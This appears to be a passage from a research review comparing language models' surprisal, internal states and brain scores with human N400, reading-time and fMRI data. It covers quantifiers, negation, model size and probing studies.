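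GRNN was somewhat sensitive to "few". Its surprisal across typical and atypical nouns together was higher after "few" than after "most" (p < 0.001). Michaelov and Bergen discounted this result because JRNN did not show it and neither network showed it with "rarely". The meaning of "few" should also have a different effect. In a sentence that starts "Few prosecutors accuse", it should make "defendants" less likely and other nouns more likely, not raise surprisal overall. The general rise could simply mean that fewer sentences in GRNN's training text start with "few" than with "most", which made its predictions less certain.

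The human effect is small, as Michaelov and colleagues note. In the "few" experiment, the quantifier did not change the N400 overall, and its interaction with noun type appeared only when the analysis also took electrode position into account. The networks' p-values don't measure how much their surprisal changed. The networks may therefore have had the human pattern even though nobody detected it.

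### Two verdicts from the same probabilities

Michaelov and Bergen returned to these sentences with much larger models in *"Rarely" a problem?* (2022). They reported inverse scaling, where performance gets worse as models get bigger. Larger models did better after "most" but worse after "few". Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, reanalysed their published probabilities and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The two analyses used the same 960 sentences and the same models (GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, OPT, GPT-3 and InstructGPT, with between 125 million and 175 billion weights), and differed only in how they defined success.

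An invented example shows how this can happen. The numbers are surprisals in bits.

| Context | Smaller model: "mail" | Smaller model: "oil" | Larger model: "mail" | Larger model: "oil" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postmen carry | 10 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Most postmen carry | 10 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Few postmen carry | 10 | 9 | 7 | 11 |

The 2022 score compares the surprisal of the two nouns within one sentence. A model is right after "most" if "mail" has the lower surprisal, and right after "few" if "oil" does. The smaller model ignores the quantifier but still gets "few" right, because it doesn't associate postmen with mail. The larger model gets "few" wrong, even though changing "most" to "few" correctly raises its surprisal for "mail" and lowers it for "oil".

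Gupta scored the same sentences with the quantifiers removed and got almost identical curves, which is evidence that the original score mostly reflected how strongly each model preferred the typical noun. Larger models prefer it more, which raises their scores after "most" and lowers them after "few". Gupta also objects that "oil" is an arbitrary choice, because postmen are just as unlikely to carry fish, and a model could fail with one noun and pass with the other.

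Gupta's alternative keeps the noun fixed and changes the context. One version compares "few" with "most", and the other compares each quantifier with no quantifier.

| Comparison | Success after "few" | Result as models get larger |
|---|---|---|
| "Mail" with "oil", same context (2022) | "oil" is more probable than "mail" | worse for "few", better for "most" |
| Same noun, "few" with "most" (2023) | "mail" becomes less probable, or "oil" more probable | better, reaching about 61% |
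| Same noun, quantifier with no quantifier (2023) | "mail" becomes less probable, or "oil" more probable | better for "few", worse for "most" |

The first of Gupta's tests is the better guide to whether a model uses the quantifier, but 61% is a weak result. A model whose surprisals moved at random would score about 50%. If GPT-3 responded correctly in a fraction k of cases and moved at random in the others, then

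k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.61, so k = 0.22

On that assumption, the largest GPT-3 used the quantifier properly in only about a fifth of cases. The score also counts a shift of a tenth of a bit the same as a shift of five bits, so it doesn't measure whether the effect is as large as it should be.

The new inverse scaling, for "most", is less worrying than it sounds, because "Postmen carry mail" already means roughly that most of them do. If a model captures this meaning, its prediction should change little when "most" is added, but it would then fail Gupta's second test. The larger model in the invented example fails in this way.

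Neither paper's score measures whether models behave like the N400. A test of that would measure how much "few" shrinks the typical noun's advantage. In the invented larger model, "mail" has a 9-bit advantage over "oil" after "most" and a 4-bit advantage after "few". This matches the human pattern, in which the advantage weakens but remains. The 2022 score would count both this model and readers' N400s as wrong after "few", so a low score on that test is not evidence of a mismatch with the N400.

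### When readers use the quantifier in time

The human result also depends on context. In a 2015 experiment described by Freunberger and Nieuwland, Urbach and colleagues first told readers that "Alex was an unusual toddler", then gave them a sentence about whether most or few children prefer vegetables or sweets. After this introduction, the more plausible noun produced the smaller N400 with either quantifier. Oddly, this happened only when readers did not have to judge plausibility.

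In *Quantification, prediction, and the online impact of sentence truth-value* (Nieuwland, 2016), participants read sentences such as "Few gardeners plant their flowers during the winter". When the critical word was hard to predict, whether it made the sentence true affected the N400 after "most", but not in the same way after "few". The more predictable the word was, the more similar the effects were for the two quantifiers. Nieuwland concludes that a quantifier has its full effect on the N400 only when readers can combine it with what they know to predict a particular word.

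Hearing the sentences seems to help as well. Freunberger and Nieuwland played recordings of sentences like "Practically no postmen prefer delivering mail when the weather is bad". Words that made a sentence false produced a more negative response than words that made it true, by about 0.5 microvolts after "practically all" and about 1.0 after "practically no". The two effects did not differ reliably, and neither depended on how predictable the word was. When people had read the same sentences one word at a time, the truth effect appeared after both quantifiers only for predictable words. Freunberger and Nieuwland suggest that the rhythm and intonation of speech help listeners to predict.

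These results give little reason to expect a large effect from any predictor on the 2010 sentences. Learning that few prosecutors accuse someone rules out very little about whom they do accuse, so even a reader who fully understands "few" has no strong new prediction. A fairer test would give a model the sentences about toddlers or the weather, where the quantifier makes a particular word likely, and compare the size of the change in surprisal with the change in the N400. The 2022 and 2023 analyses stop at GPT-3 and InstructGPT, so they don't show whether models from 2025 and 2026 under-predict the effect of "few". *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) says that newer models that take both images and text perform poorly with quantifiers, but it lists several possible causes, including trouble estimating how many objects a picture contains.

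### "A robin is not a bird"

The N400 does not always depend on whether a negated sentence is true. In *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983) showed people sentences such as "A sparrow is a vehicle" and "A sparrow is not a vehicle" and asked them to indicate whether each was true. Between about 250 and 450 milliseconds, the response was more negative to false endings in affirmative sentences and to true endings in negative ones. "Vehicle" produced the larger response in both cases because it isn't closely related to "sparrow". The N400 to "bird" was as small in "A robin is not a bird" as in "A robin is a bird".

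The people in this experiment were judging whether sentences were true, so the small N400 can't mean that they ignored "not" altogether. Fischler and colleagues concluded that readers first work out the statement without the negation and only then reject it. The response times fitted this account. People took longer to accept a true negative sentence than to reject a false one, as if the mismatch between "sparrow" and "vehicle" had slowed them down.

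Another possible reason is that hardly anyone would say "A robin is not a tree", because nobody supposes that it is. Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, therefore compared negative sentences that people would naturally say with ones they would not. The table gives people's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how natural the true version was, and the N400 results from 24 readers.

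| Negative sentence | True word | False word | Naturalness of true version | N400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very … | dangerous | safe | 3.9 | larger for the false word |
| Bulletproof vests aren't very … | dangerous | safe | 1.9 | no reliable difference |

In the natural sentences, truth affected the N400 just as much with "isn't" as with "is". Readers can evidently apply a negation within 400 milliseconds when it serves a purpose. But Nieuwland and Kuperberg accept that "robin" and "bird" are more closely related than the words in their own sentences, and that this closer relationship may have largely determined the earlier result.

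*The N400 is not blind to truth-value violations in predictable negated contexts* (Farshchi, 2026) reports an experiment, still in progress, that separates truth from relatedness more directly. In one example, a patient is described as deeply asleep after surgery, and the next sentence is either "the patient was not awake" or "the patient was not asleep". Data from the first 15 people, a small sample, show a larger N400 to "asleep", the false ending. If the description favours either word by association, it should favour "asleep", so relatedness is unlikely to explain the result.

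### How BERT handled the same sentences

In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) tested two versions of BERT, with 110 and 340 million weights, on the robin sentences. Ettinger chose experiments in which the N400 had differed from people's considered judgements, to see whether a model would make the same mistakes. The table shows how often each version gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one.

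| Sentences | Smaller BERT | Larger BERT |
|---|---|---|
| A robin is a bird / tree | 100% | 100% |
| A robin is not a bird / tree | 0% | 0% |
| Natural negative sentences from Nieuwland and Kuperberg | 87.5% | 100% |
| Less natural negative sentences from Nieuwland and Kuperberg | 0% | 0% |

The larger BERT's top completions of "A robin is not a" were "robin" and "bird". It succeeded on natural sentences, such as one about how difficult smokers find it to quit, but only a handful were tested. Ettinger suspects that this success reflects how often such statements occur in text rather than a grasp of "not".

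This test has the same limitation as the 2022 score for quantifiers. It compares "bird" with "tree" in one context, so it can't detect whether "not" made "bird" less likely. Truth is also a questionable standard for a predictor, since few writers would continue "A robin is not a" with "tree". A model that reads from left to right could even reasonably predict "bird", because the sentence might continue as "bird of prey". Ettinger ruled out such continuations for BERT by placing a full stop after the missing word.

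*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) tested six open models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, on prompts like "An animal that cannot fly is a". The models preferred the correct word to the wrong one (here, "bird") only 45% to 58% of the time. Yet in 95% to 98% of cases, adding the negation made the correct word more likely relative to the wrong one. Negation nearly always affected the models' predictions in the right direction, but often too weakly to overturn a strong association.

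Newer commercial models still make such errors when they answer questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions like "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?". When the first answer was right, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated it under negation in about 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. Neither is its developer's strongest model. The models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident of it, much as a strong association keeps "bird" likely after "not". The questions are as unnatural as the sentence about bulletproof vests, and a reader might think the "not" was a mistake.

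Model size does not have a consistent effect. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study by Truong and colleagues in which larger versions of models such as GPT-3 handled negation no better than smaller ones, or worse, unless they had further training to follow instructions. In the tests by Yoon and colleagues, the instruction-trained Gemma 3 improved with size, repeating its answer in 61% of cases with 4 billion weights but 37% with 27 billion.

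### Why a match can hide a missing meaning

BERT failed Ettinger's test because its predictions followed much the same pattern as readers' N400s. Like readers in the 1983 study, it favoured "bird" with or without "not", and like readers in the 2008 study, it favoured true endings when the negation was natural. A program that deleted every "not" before predicting the next word would also match the robin result, because its surprisal for "bird" would be identical in the two sentences. That program would not represent what "A robin is not a bird" means. Readers show the same N400 pattern but do represent the meaning, which they use moments later to judge the sentence false. The match therefore can't show that a model has combined "not" with the rest of the sentence.

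A change in surprisal doesn't prove that a model understands quantity either. GRNN's surprisal rose after "few" for typical and atypical nouns together, which could happen without any such understanding. Better evidence would be typical nouns such as "mail" becoming less likely after "few" and atypical ones such as "oil" becoming more likely, across many sentences and several nouns. Even then, a model might have learned which nouns tend to follow "few" in particular phrases, so the test would need combinations that are rare in its training text. Results for swapped roles need the same caution, because a model that ignored the swap would also match readers' small N400.

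## Whether better language models match brain responses better

Most of the models with documented mismatches are small by the standards of 2026. If the mismatches come from weak models, they should shrink as models improve. GPT-3 fit the N400 better than GPT-2, but the two differ in training text as well as size. The best fit doesn't always come from a very large model. *The more human-like the language model* (2022) compared 43 transformers on N400 data, and the most reliable were OPT-6.7B and GPT-J, with roughly 6 to 7 billion weights each.

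The Pythia family of open models allows a cleaner comparison because all its sizes learned from the same text with the same code, and the developers released copies saved at many points during training. In *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time*, Michaelov and Bergen (2026) used Pythia models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights, both before training and after up to 300 billion tokens of training. They calculated surprisal for the words in nine N400 data sets and four reading-time data sets. They tested whether the fit of regressions using these surprisal values, measured by AIC, depended on a model's size and amount of training.

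| | Fit to reading times | Fit to the N400 |
|---|---|---|
| More training, up to 2 billion tokens | better (χ² = 10.21, p = 0.0299) | poor throughout, no change |
| More training, after 2 billion tokens | worse (χ² = 10.19, p = 0.0299) | better (χ² = 24.02, p = 0.0001) |
| Larger model, after 2 billion tokens | worse (χ² = 11.20, p = 0.0254) | better (χ² = 24.31, p < 0.0001) |

After 2 billion tokens, further training also improved the N400 fit more in larger models (χ² = 8.87, p = 0.0439). (The p-values seem to include a correction for multiple tests, since a χ² of 10.2 would otherwise give a p-value of about 0.001.)

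Better models match the N400 better on average, though not in every data set. *Revenge of the Fallen* (Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen, 2024) compared 14 models of up to 3 billion weights, some from the Pythia family and others from two newer recurrent designs. Larger models fitted significantly better in four of six N400 data sets, all of which are also among the nine. One of the two exceptions was the data from *Strong Prediction*, the main evidence for the view that prediction explains the N400.

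Michaelov and Bergen also compared the models' progress with their scores on standard language tests. During the first 2 billion tokens of training, the models improved most at simple next-word prediction. After that, their gains came increasingly in producing text that makes sense as a whole. Michaelov and Bergen suggest that reading times may depend more on surface statistics, such as which words often occur together, and the N400 more on meaning.

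The flat N400 fit in the first phase is good evidence for this, because the models were learning a great deal about surface statistics then and the fit didn't improve. The later improvement is harder to interpret. Models also learn facts, rare words and longer-range connections in the later phase, and any of these could improve the fit.

### Predicting rare words too well

The most detailed explanation for the decline in reading-time fit is that large models predict rare words better than people can. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) gives the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo". Suppose a small model gives "Tupelo" a probability of 1/1,024, which is a surprisal of 10 bits, and a large one gives it 1/2, which is 1 bit. If each bit adds 4 milliseconds of reading time, the small model predicts a slowdown of 40 milliseconds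 and the large one only 4. The small model's prediction will be closer for readers who don't know where Presley was born.

*Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (Oh, Yue and Schuler, 2024) tested this explanation with 25 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Pythia families, the largest with 66 billion weights. The researchers used four collections of reading times for English stories, articles and a novel. They fitted a regression for each model, sorted the words into five equal groups by frequency, and calculated the regression's error in each group.

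In all four collections, the errors were largest for the rarest fifth of words, where larger models also did worst relative to smaller ones. The larger models gave these words much lower surprisal, so the regressions predicted reading times that were too short. Larger models also did somewhat worse on common words. Their surprisals are lower overall, so the regression assigns more milliseconds to each bit, which makes some predicted times too long.

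Versions of the Pythia models saved during training show when this develops. For the first 1,000 training steps (about 2.1 billion tokens), models of different sizes gave similar surprisals, and learning about rarer words improved the fit to reading times. From step 2,000 onward, the larger models predicted rare words better than the smaller ones did, and their errors on reading times grew faster.

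To find out why larger models predict rare words better, Oh and colleagues then limited the Pythia models to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens. Surprisal at rare words rose as the context got shorter, and it rose more in the larger models, which had evidently relied more on distant words. But the larger models still predicted rare words better with only nine tokens, so they must also have learned stronger connections between nearby words.

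Oh and Linzen attribute both advantages to memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, whereas Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion, about 150,000 times as many. Transformers can also look back at the exact words of a long text. When a passage repeats, they predict the second copy almost perfectly, unlike people.

Oh and Linzen describe the evidence as observational and preliminary. They propose measuring reading times for factual sentences and then asking the same readers whether they already knew each fact. If the explanation is right, a large model's surprisal should fit reading times much better for the readers who knew the fact.

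### Short sequences of words

In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, James Michaelov and Roger Levy propose instead that reading times mostly follow the statistics of very short word sequences. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and a bigram probability is the probability of a word given only the word before it.

Their argument starts from the timing of eye movements in reading. On first reaching a word, readers usually look at it for less than 250 milliseconds, and they spend roughly 110 to 150 of those milliseconds preparing the next eye movement. Michaelov and Levy calculate that readers typically start preparing to leave a word no more than 450 milliseconds after they first looked at the previous one. The N400 to that previous word is still under way then. Readers could already have a prediction based on the identity of the last word, but probably not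 one based on the full meaning of the sentence.

They first counted word sequences in six collections of text, with up to trillions of tokens, and compared the resulting surprisals with the eye movements of 470 people. Word frequency and bigrams correlated best with reading times, and the correlation weakened as the sequences got longer. For frequency and bigrams, using more text did not weaken the correlation and, if anything, strengthened it slightly.

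They then tested three families of language models at many points in training. The more closely a model's surprisals resembled bigram surprisals, the more closely they correlated with reading times. For the time readers spent on a word before first leaving it, a model's similarity to bigrams and its correlation with reading times were themselves correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 in every combination of model family and data set.

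These high figures only weakly distinguish the two explanations, because both predict a peak at about the same time. Pythia's predictions most resemble those of a bigram model at around step 1,000, shortly before its larger versions become better than its smaller ones at predicting rare words. One way to separate the explanations would be to remove the rarest fifth of words and check whether the most bigram-like models still fit best.

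The proposal is also limited to natural text. Michaelov and Levy accept that more distant words affect reading, but they expect the effect to be hard to detect in ordinary prose, which writers don't design to cause difficulty.

### Brain scans and the choice of text

Larger language models predict the N400 better but reading times worse. Lin and Schuler (2025) found that larger models also predict fMRI data worse, so the improvement with size doesn't extend to all brain responses. Their paper, *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families on measurements of blood flow in the brain's language regions.

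In one data set, 78 people listened to stories, and larger models' surprisals predicted their brain responses less well (p < 0.01). In the other, small groups read short passages, and the result was the same but weaker (p < 0.05). When Lin and Schuler averaged the responses across people, only the first result remained significant. The analysis of the second data set also used the surprisal of a sentence's last word to predict the response to the whole sentence, which is a crude match.

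Lin and Schuler suspect that rare words are responsible here too, but did not test this. Their equations included word length but not word frequency in the first data set, and included neither in the second. According to Oh and colleagues, smaller models' surprisals carry more information about frequency. Some of the smaller models' advantage in the fMRI data could therefore come from frequency rather than better predictions.

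The kind of text may matter more than the kind of measurement. The nine N400 data sets come from experiments with specially written sentences, while the four reading-time data sets and both fMRI data sets use connected text.

| Measure | Text | Fit of larger models |
|---|---|---|
| N400 (nine data sets) | sentences written for experiments | better |
| Reading times (four data sets) | natural text | worse |
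| fMRI (two data sets) | stories or short passages | worse |
| Reading times (one further data set) | sentences written for an experiment | better |

The last row comes from *Revenge of the Fallen*, which included an experiment by Trevor Brothers and Gina Kuperberg that measured the reading times of 216 people. The sentences varied in how predictable they made the critical word, as in most N400 experiments. The effect of model size was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but models that were better at predicting words fit these reading times significantly better.

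This is only one data set, but it weakens the conclusion that the N400 reflects meaning while reading times reflect surface statistics. The rare-word explanation could account for all the results in the table. Experimenters tend to write sentences about everyday situations that any reader can follow, so information about where famous people were born does little to improve a large model's predictions. A better test would measure the N400 and reading times for the same natural text, and check whether larger models fit both measures worse at rare names.

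### When average fit improves and a mismatch grows

The N400 trend seems to conflict with the German restaurant experiment. LeoLM, the largest model, predicted an N400 effect for "menu" after John left the restaurant, but readers showed none. Krieger and colleagues found that the middle-sized model, GerPT-2 large, had the best overall fit to the N400 in both this experiment and the axe experiment. However, LeoLM also differs from the other two models in design and training text, so size may not explain its poorer fit.

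Even if LeoLM had fitted best overall, there would be no contradiction. Suppose that 95 of 100 sentences are ordinary and that the other five each contain a word that is related to the context but unlikely to come next, as in "left the restaurant". The invented numbers below are average squared errors in predicting the N400.

| Model | 95 ordinary sentences | 5 conflicting sentences | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
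| Smaller | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.85 |
| Larger | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.48 |

The larger model's error on the conflicting sentences is three times the smaller model's, but its overall error is about 10% lower. Its error is 0.5 lower on each ordinary sentence and 2.0 higher on each conflicting one, so its average error is lower as long as conflicting sentences make up less than a fifth of the data. They are probably much rarer than that in ordinary text.

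Models can also get worse at some language tasks as they train. In exploratory work, James A. Michaelov found eight such tasks for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, even though its general performance stayed high. On five of them, larger models declined more.

Average fit therefore can't show whether the mismatches in this report are shrinking, and they may change in different directions. A model that learns more about restaurants should give "menu" a higher surprisal after "left", which moves it away from the N400, while a model that uses "few" properly should move closer to readers. A better grasp of grammar gives no reason to expect lower surprisal for "The hearty meal was devouring". Researchers could check this by running the original sentences through the saved Pythia models and tracking each difference between conditions relative to the effect of an unrelated word.

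### Newer and instruction-trained models

*EEGym* (Hutchinson, Baek and Cy, 2026), a course project at MIT, extended the comparison to Qwen3, a 2025 model family. It combined 45,879 trials from 98 people in three experiments, including Frank and colleagues' sentences from novels. Among 13 base models (trained only to predict text) from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen3 families, larger ones fitted the N400 better, with a correlation of 0.68 between fit and the logarithm of size (p < 0.05). The Qwen3 base models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, followed the same trend as the older families.

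Hutchinson and colleagues also tested versions of Qwen3 that were further trained to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. These fitted the N400 worse than base models of the same size, although their fit also seemed to improve with size. The further training probably worsens the fit by moving the model's probabilities away from those of ordinary text, but the researchers did not test which part of the training was responsible.

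They also tried several alternatives to surprisal, including two that earlier studies had linked to the N400. Li and Futrell's shallow surprisal improved AIC by only 2 to 8 points, compared with more than 150 for ordinary surprisal from nearly every model. The Sentence Gestalt update did not improve the fit once the equations included word frequency, length and position, which is strong evidence against it as a general predictor of the N400. Shallow surprisal's small improvement matters less, because Li and Futrell designed the measure for anomalous sentences, and average fit is weak evidence about those.

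The largest Pythia model has 12 billion weights, and the largest Qwen3 model in this project has 14 billion. The strongest models of 2026 are far larger and also have extensive training after the base stage, so the trend may not hold for them. Earlier studies found that better language models fitted reading times better, and this relationship reversed only when researchers began testing more powerful models in about 2022.

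## Whether a model's internal states hold meaning that its predictions do not show

Nearly all the known mismatches with the N400 are mismatches in surprisal, a single number computed from a language model's final output. A model's internal states can differ clearly between two sentences even when it assigns the next word almost the same probability in both. When surprisal does not change, the internal states may lack the relevant information, or they may contain it but have it influence the prediction very little.

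An invented example shows how the second case could arise. Suppose that only two numbers in the last layer affect the score of "served". One, a, reflects how closely the verb is related to the nouns before it. The other, b, is 1 if the nouns are in the right roles and −1 if they are not:

score = 2a + 0.1b

A word's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. Swapping "customer" and "waitress" leaves a unchanged and changes b from 1 to −1, which lowers the score by 0.2. If the scores of the other words stay the same, surprisal rises by at most 0.2 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 0.3 bits. An experimenter comparing surprisals would see almost no difference, although b separates the two sentences perfectly.

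### What a probe can find

Researchers look for information like b with a probe, a simple classifier that they train on the model's internal states without changing the model. They collect the states at the verb for many plausible and implausible sentences, label each one, and fit a logistic regression:

P(implausible) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + c))

Here h₁ to hₙ are the numbers in one layer, and training sets the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant c. The researchers repeat this for every layer and test each probe on sentences left out of its training. This test is essential because, with 1,024 numbers per layer and only a couple of hundred sentences, a probe can usually sort its training sentences perfectly even if the labels are random.

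A successful probe shows that a layer contains information that correlates with the label. That information may be more superficial than what the researcher had in mind, and the model may not use it. A failed probe shows even less, because the layer may still contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

Lee and colleagues probed four of their models for the plausibility of the verb. They put both sentences of each pair in the same set, training or test, so that a probe could not simply match a verb in the test set to its counterpart in the training set.

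| Change to the sentence | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium and BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb form changed ("devoured" / "devouring") | near-perfect | near-perfect | near-perfect |
| Noun replaced or roles swapped | little better than chance | up to about 70% | up to about 80–90% |

For the changed verb forms, a probe needed only the ending to get a near-perfect score.

Swapped roles are a better test because both sentences contain the same words. RoBERTa's score is good evidence that its states encode whether a verb suits the roles before it, though a shortcut could explain part of the score. Nouns like "waitress" name people who typically do things for or to others, and in the plausible sentences they tend to come right before the verb. A probe could learn to detect that kind of noun in that position. Sentence pairs in which either person could equally well perform some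 other action would help rule this out.

In the three larger models, accuracy rose gradually through the layers, with a marked increase in the middle ones. RoBERTa's accuracy on swapped roles then fell from about 90% to about 70% in the last layers, so examining only the end of the network would underestimate what it had computed earlier.

Probes can also miss a distinction that surprisal shows. GPT-2 small's probes did little better than chance even when a noun had been replaced, yet its surprisal was clearly sensitive to that change. This is probably because the two methods use the model's states at different words. GPT-2 computes the surprisal of "hired" from its state at the previous word, whereas the probe examines its state at "hired", which the model uses to predict the next word. That later state need not record how unlikely "hired" was.

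### Errors of meaning and errors of grammar

Probes can find implausible verbs, and they can also show at which layer a misfit first becomes detectable. *In Machina N400* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) reports a test of Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion weights and 32 layers, on 1,520 sentences. Half were sensible, such as "The baker near the school bakes bread", and half ended in a misfit such as "sunlight". The researchers scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random nonsensical sentence above a random sensible one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes beat guessing reliably only in layers 18 to 30, with a peak of 0.723 at layer 22. The researchers see a parallel with theories in which readers work out the grammar of a sentence before its meaning.

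The late start is weaker evidence than it looks, because each probe received only one number per sentence, the average of all the activations in the layer. If a misfit raises some activations and lowers others by the same amount, that average doesn't move. A second analysis suggests that the average did miss something. It used the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the states vary in:

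participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

Each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. Two directions with variances of 4 and 4 give a ratio of 2, while 7 and 1 give 1.28. In the first six layers, the nonsensical sentences varied in slightly more directions than the sensible ones, by at most 1.9, so the two sets seemed to differ even in layers where the probes found nothing.

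Both results could also come from the nouns themselves. If "sunlight" is a nonsensical ending in both the training and test sentences, a probe can learn the word and ignore the rest of the sentence. The researchers mention this risk, which they could remove by using every noun equally often as a sensible and a nonsensical ending. They also did not test human readers on these sentences, so the parallel with the N400 is only an analogy between the order of the model's layers and the timing of a brain response.

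Komissarenko, Voloshina and colleagues (2025), in *SIGNAL*, recorded 21 readers' brain responses to 600 Russian sentences and probed all 12 layers of ruBERT, a Russian version of BERT, on the same sentences. The sentences came in sets of four that differed only in the object. In one set, the parties signed "an agreement", "childhood", "an agreement" in the wrong grammatical case, or "childhood" in the wrong case. The readers showed larger N400 effects for the two endings with the wrong meaning than for the grammatical error alone. In ruBERT, errors of meaning were easier to tell from correct sentences than grammatical errors were, double errors were the easiest, and the middle and upper layers gave the best results.

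The errors therefore ranked in the same order in the model's states and the readers' brain responses, but not in surprisal at "devouring". However, probe accuracy does not measure the size of an effect, and the order depends on which errors were chosen. To create the errors of meaning, the researchers picked the word whose embedding was furthest from the original object's. Any system that represents how related words are should detect such a word. A subtler error of meaning might have been harder to detect than the wrong case.

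The contrast with the near-perfect scores for "devouring" also has a simple explanation. Every error in that English set had the same ending, whereas Russian case endings vary with gender and number, so no single ending identifies an error.

### Predictions from the middle of the network

Probes need labels that a researcher supplies. Another method asks what the model would predict if it stopped early. Normally, only the last layer's state goes through the output step, which turns it into a score for every word in the vocabulary. The logit lens sends an earlier layer's state h straight to that step. The tuned lens first applies a correction, trained to make the result resemble the model's final prediction:

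- logit lens: scores = normalized(h) × W
- tuned lens: scores = normalized(h × A + c) × W

W contains the model's own output weights, and A and c are the correction for that layer. Either way, each layer gives a probability for each word, and therefore a surprisal.

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, did this for 21 models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, the largest with 66 billion weights. In most of the reading-time data, surprisal from the early or middle layers predicted how long people looked at a word better than surprisal from the last layers did. When the researchers used each model's best layer, larger models generally fitted the human data as well as smaller ones or better, so the decline in fit with size is largely limited to the final layers. The finding doesn't depend on one lucky layer, although larger models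 have more layers to choose from and therefore more chances of a lucky fit. In most of the reading-time comparisons for models with over a billion weights, a majority of the inner layers beat the best final-layer result in the same family.

The N400 results are less uniform. The table shows how much surprisal improved the fit, averaged over the models, for three of the eight data sets (log-likelihood per word, multiplied by 1,000). One of the three is from a 2007 experiment by Kara Federmeier and colleagues.

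| N400 data | Method | First fifth of layers | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Strong Prediction* | logit lens | 1.07 | 1.79 | 2.37 | 2.10 | 1.13 |
| *Strong Prediction* | tuned lens | 0.95 | 1.51 | 1.70 | 1.38 | 0.99 |
| 2007 experiment | logit lens | 0.85 | 3.31 | 9.87 | 23.22 | 27.72 |
| 2007 experiment | tuned lens | 1.49 | 5.22 | 13.06 | 24.48 | 28.71 |
| Frank and colleagues' sentences from novels | logit lens | 57.45 | 33.30 | 14.01 | 12.89 | 32.26 |
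| Frank and colleagues' sentences from novels | tuned lens | 11.31 | 6.12 | 16.19 | 29.49 | 37.11 |

The last fifth of the layers gave the best fit in three of the eight data sets with the logit lens and in four with the tuned lens. The best-fitting layers were later for the N400 than for the time readers first spent on a word (p < 0.001), which suits the N400's later timing. For the sentences from novels, the best layers were at the start of the network with the logit lens but at the end with the tuned lens, so the result can depend heavily on the method. The tuned lens is probably more reliable here, because Buxó-Lugo and colleagues found few real words among the top guesses of Pythia's early layers.

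The *Strong Prediction* result matters most for the mismatches, because the prediction view is based largely on those data. Surprisal from the middle layers improved the fit about twice as much as surprisal from the last layers. GPT-3's final surprisal had seemed to exaggerate the difference between words like "incorrect" and "wrong", and surprisal from a middle layer may differ less between them. This is a guess, because Kuribayashi and colleagues did not compare the four kinds of ending.

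An inner layer can fit human data better without holding richer meaning. It may match people because it uses less of the context. Surprisal from early layers resembled bigram surprisal, while surprisal from later layers was closer to that of the most accurate model. In one large set of reading times, the inner layers helped most with long and rare words, which final layers predict too well. Computing surprisal at each layer for "devouring" and for "mail" after "few" would show whether any layer reproduces the human pattern in the sentences where final-layer surprisal fails.

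### What a high brain score shows

A brain score measures how accurately an encoding model predicts brain recordings. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared the brain scores of 43 language models on three sets of recordings. GPT-2 XL scored highest, and in one set it explained all the variation that was not due to noise. The researchers took this as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language. Networks with random weights also scored surprisingly well, which the researchers took as a sign that the transformer design itself resembles the brain.

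Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, traced much of this to how the original analysis split the data. It assigned individual moments to training or test at random, so sentences from one passage could end up in both. Brain activity changes slowly, so neighbouring moments look alike whatever the person is reading. The researchers built a baseline that contained no language, only which passage a moment belonged to and which other moments were close to it in time. With random splits, GPT-2 XL did not significantly outperform this baseline on any of the three sets. When they held out whole passages instead, the baseline's score necessarily dropped to zero, while GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed above zero.

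Holding out whole passages still leaves simple features that a language model shares with the brain. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, measured how much of GPT-2 XL's score such features could explain:

share explained = 1 − [R²(simple + GPT-2 XL) − R²(simple)] / R²(GPT-2 XL)

R² is the fraction of the variation in new recordings that a regression predicts. If GPT-2 XL alone reaches an R² of 0.030, the simple features reach 0.025, and both together reach 0.031, then GPT-2 XL adds 0.006 to the simple features. That is 20% of its own score, and the simple features explain the other 80%. The table gives the results for two fMRI experiments in which people read short passages. Each row adds features to those in the row above.

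| Features | Experiment 1 (9 people) | Experiment 2 (6 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence and its position in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| + one fixed embedding per word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| + separate embeddings for different senses of a word | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| + sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

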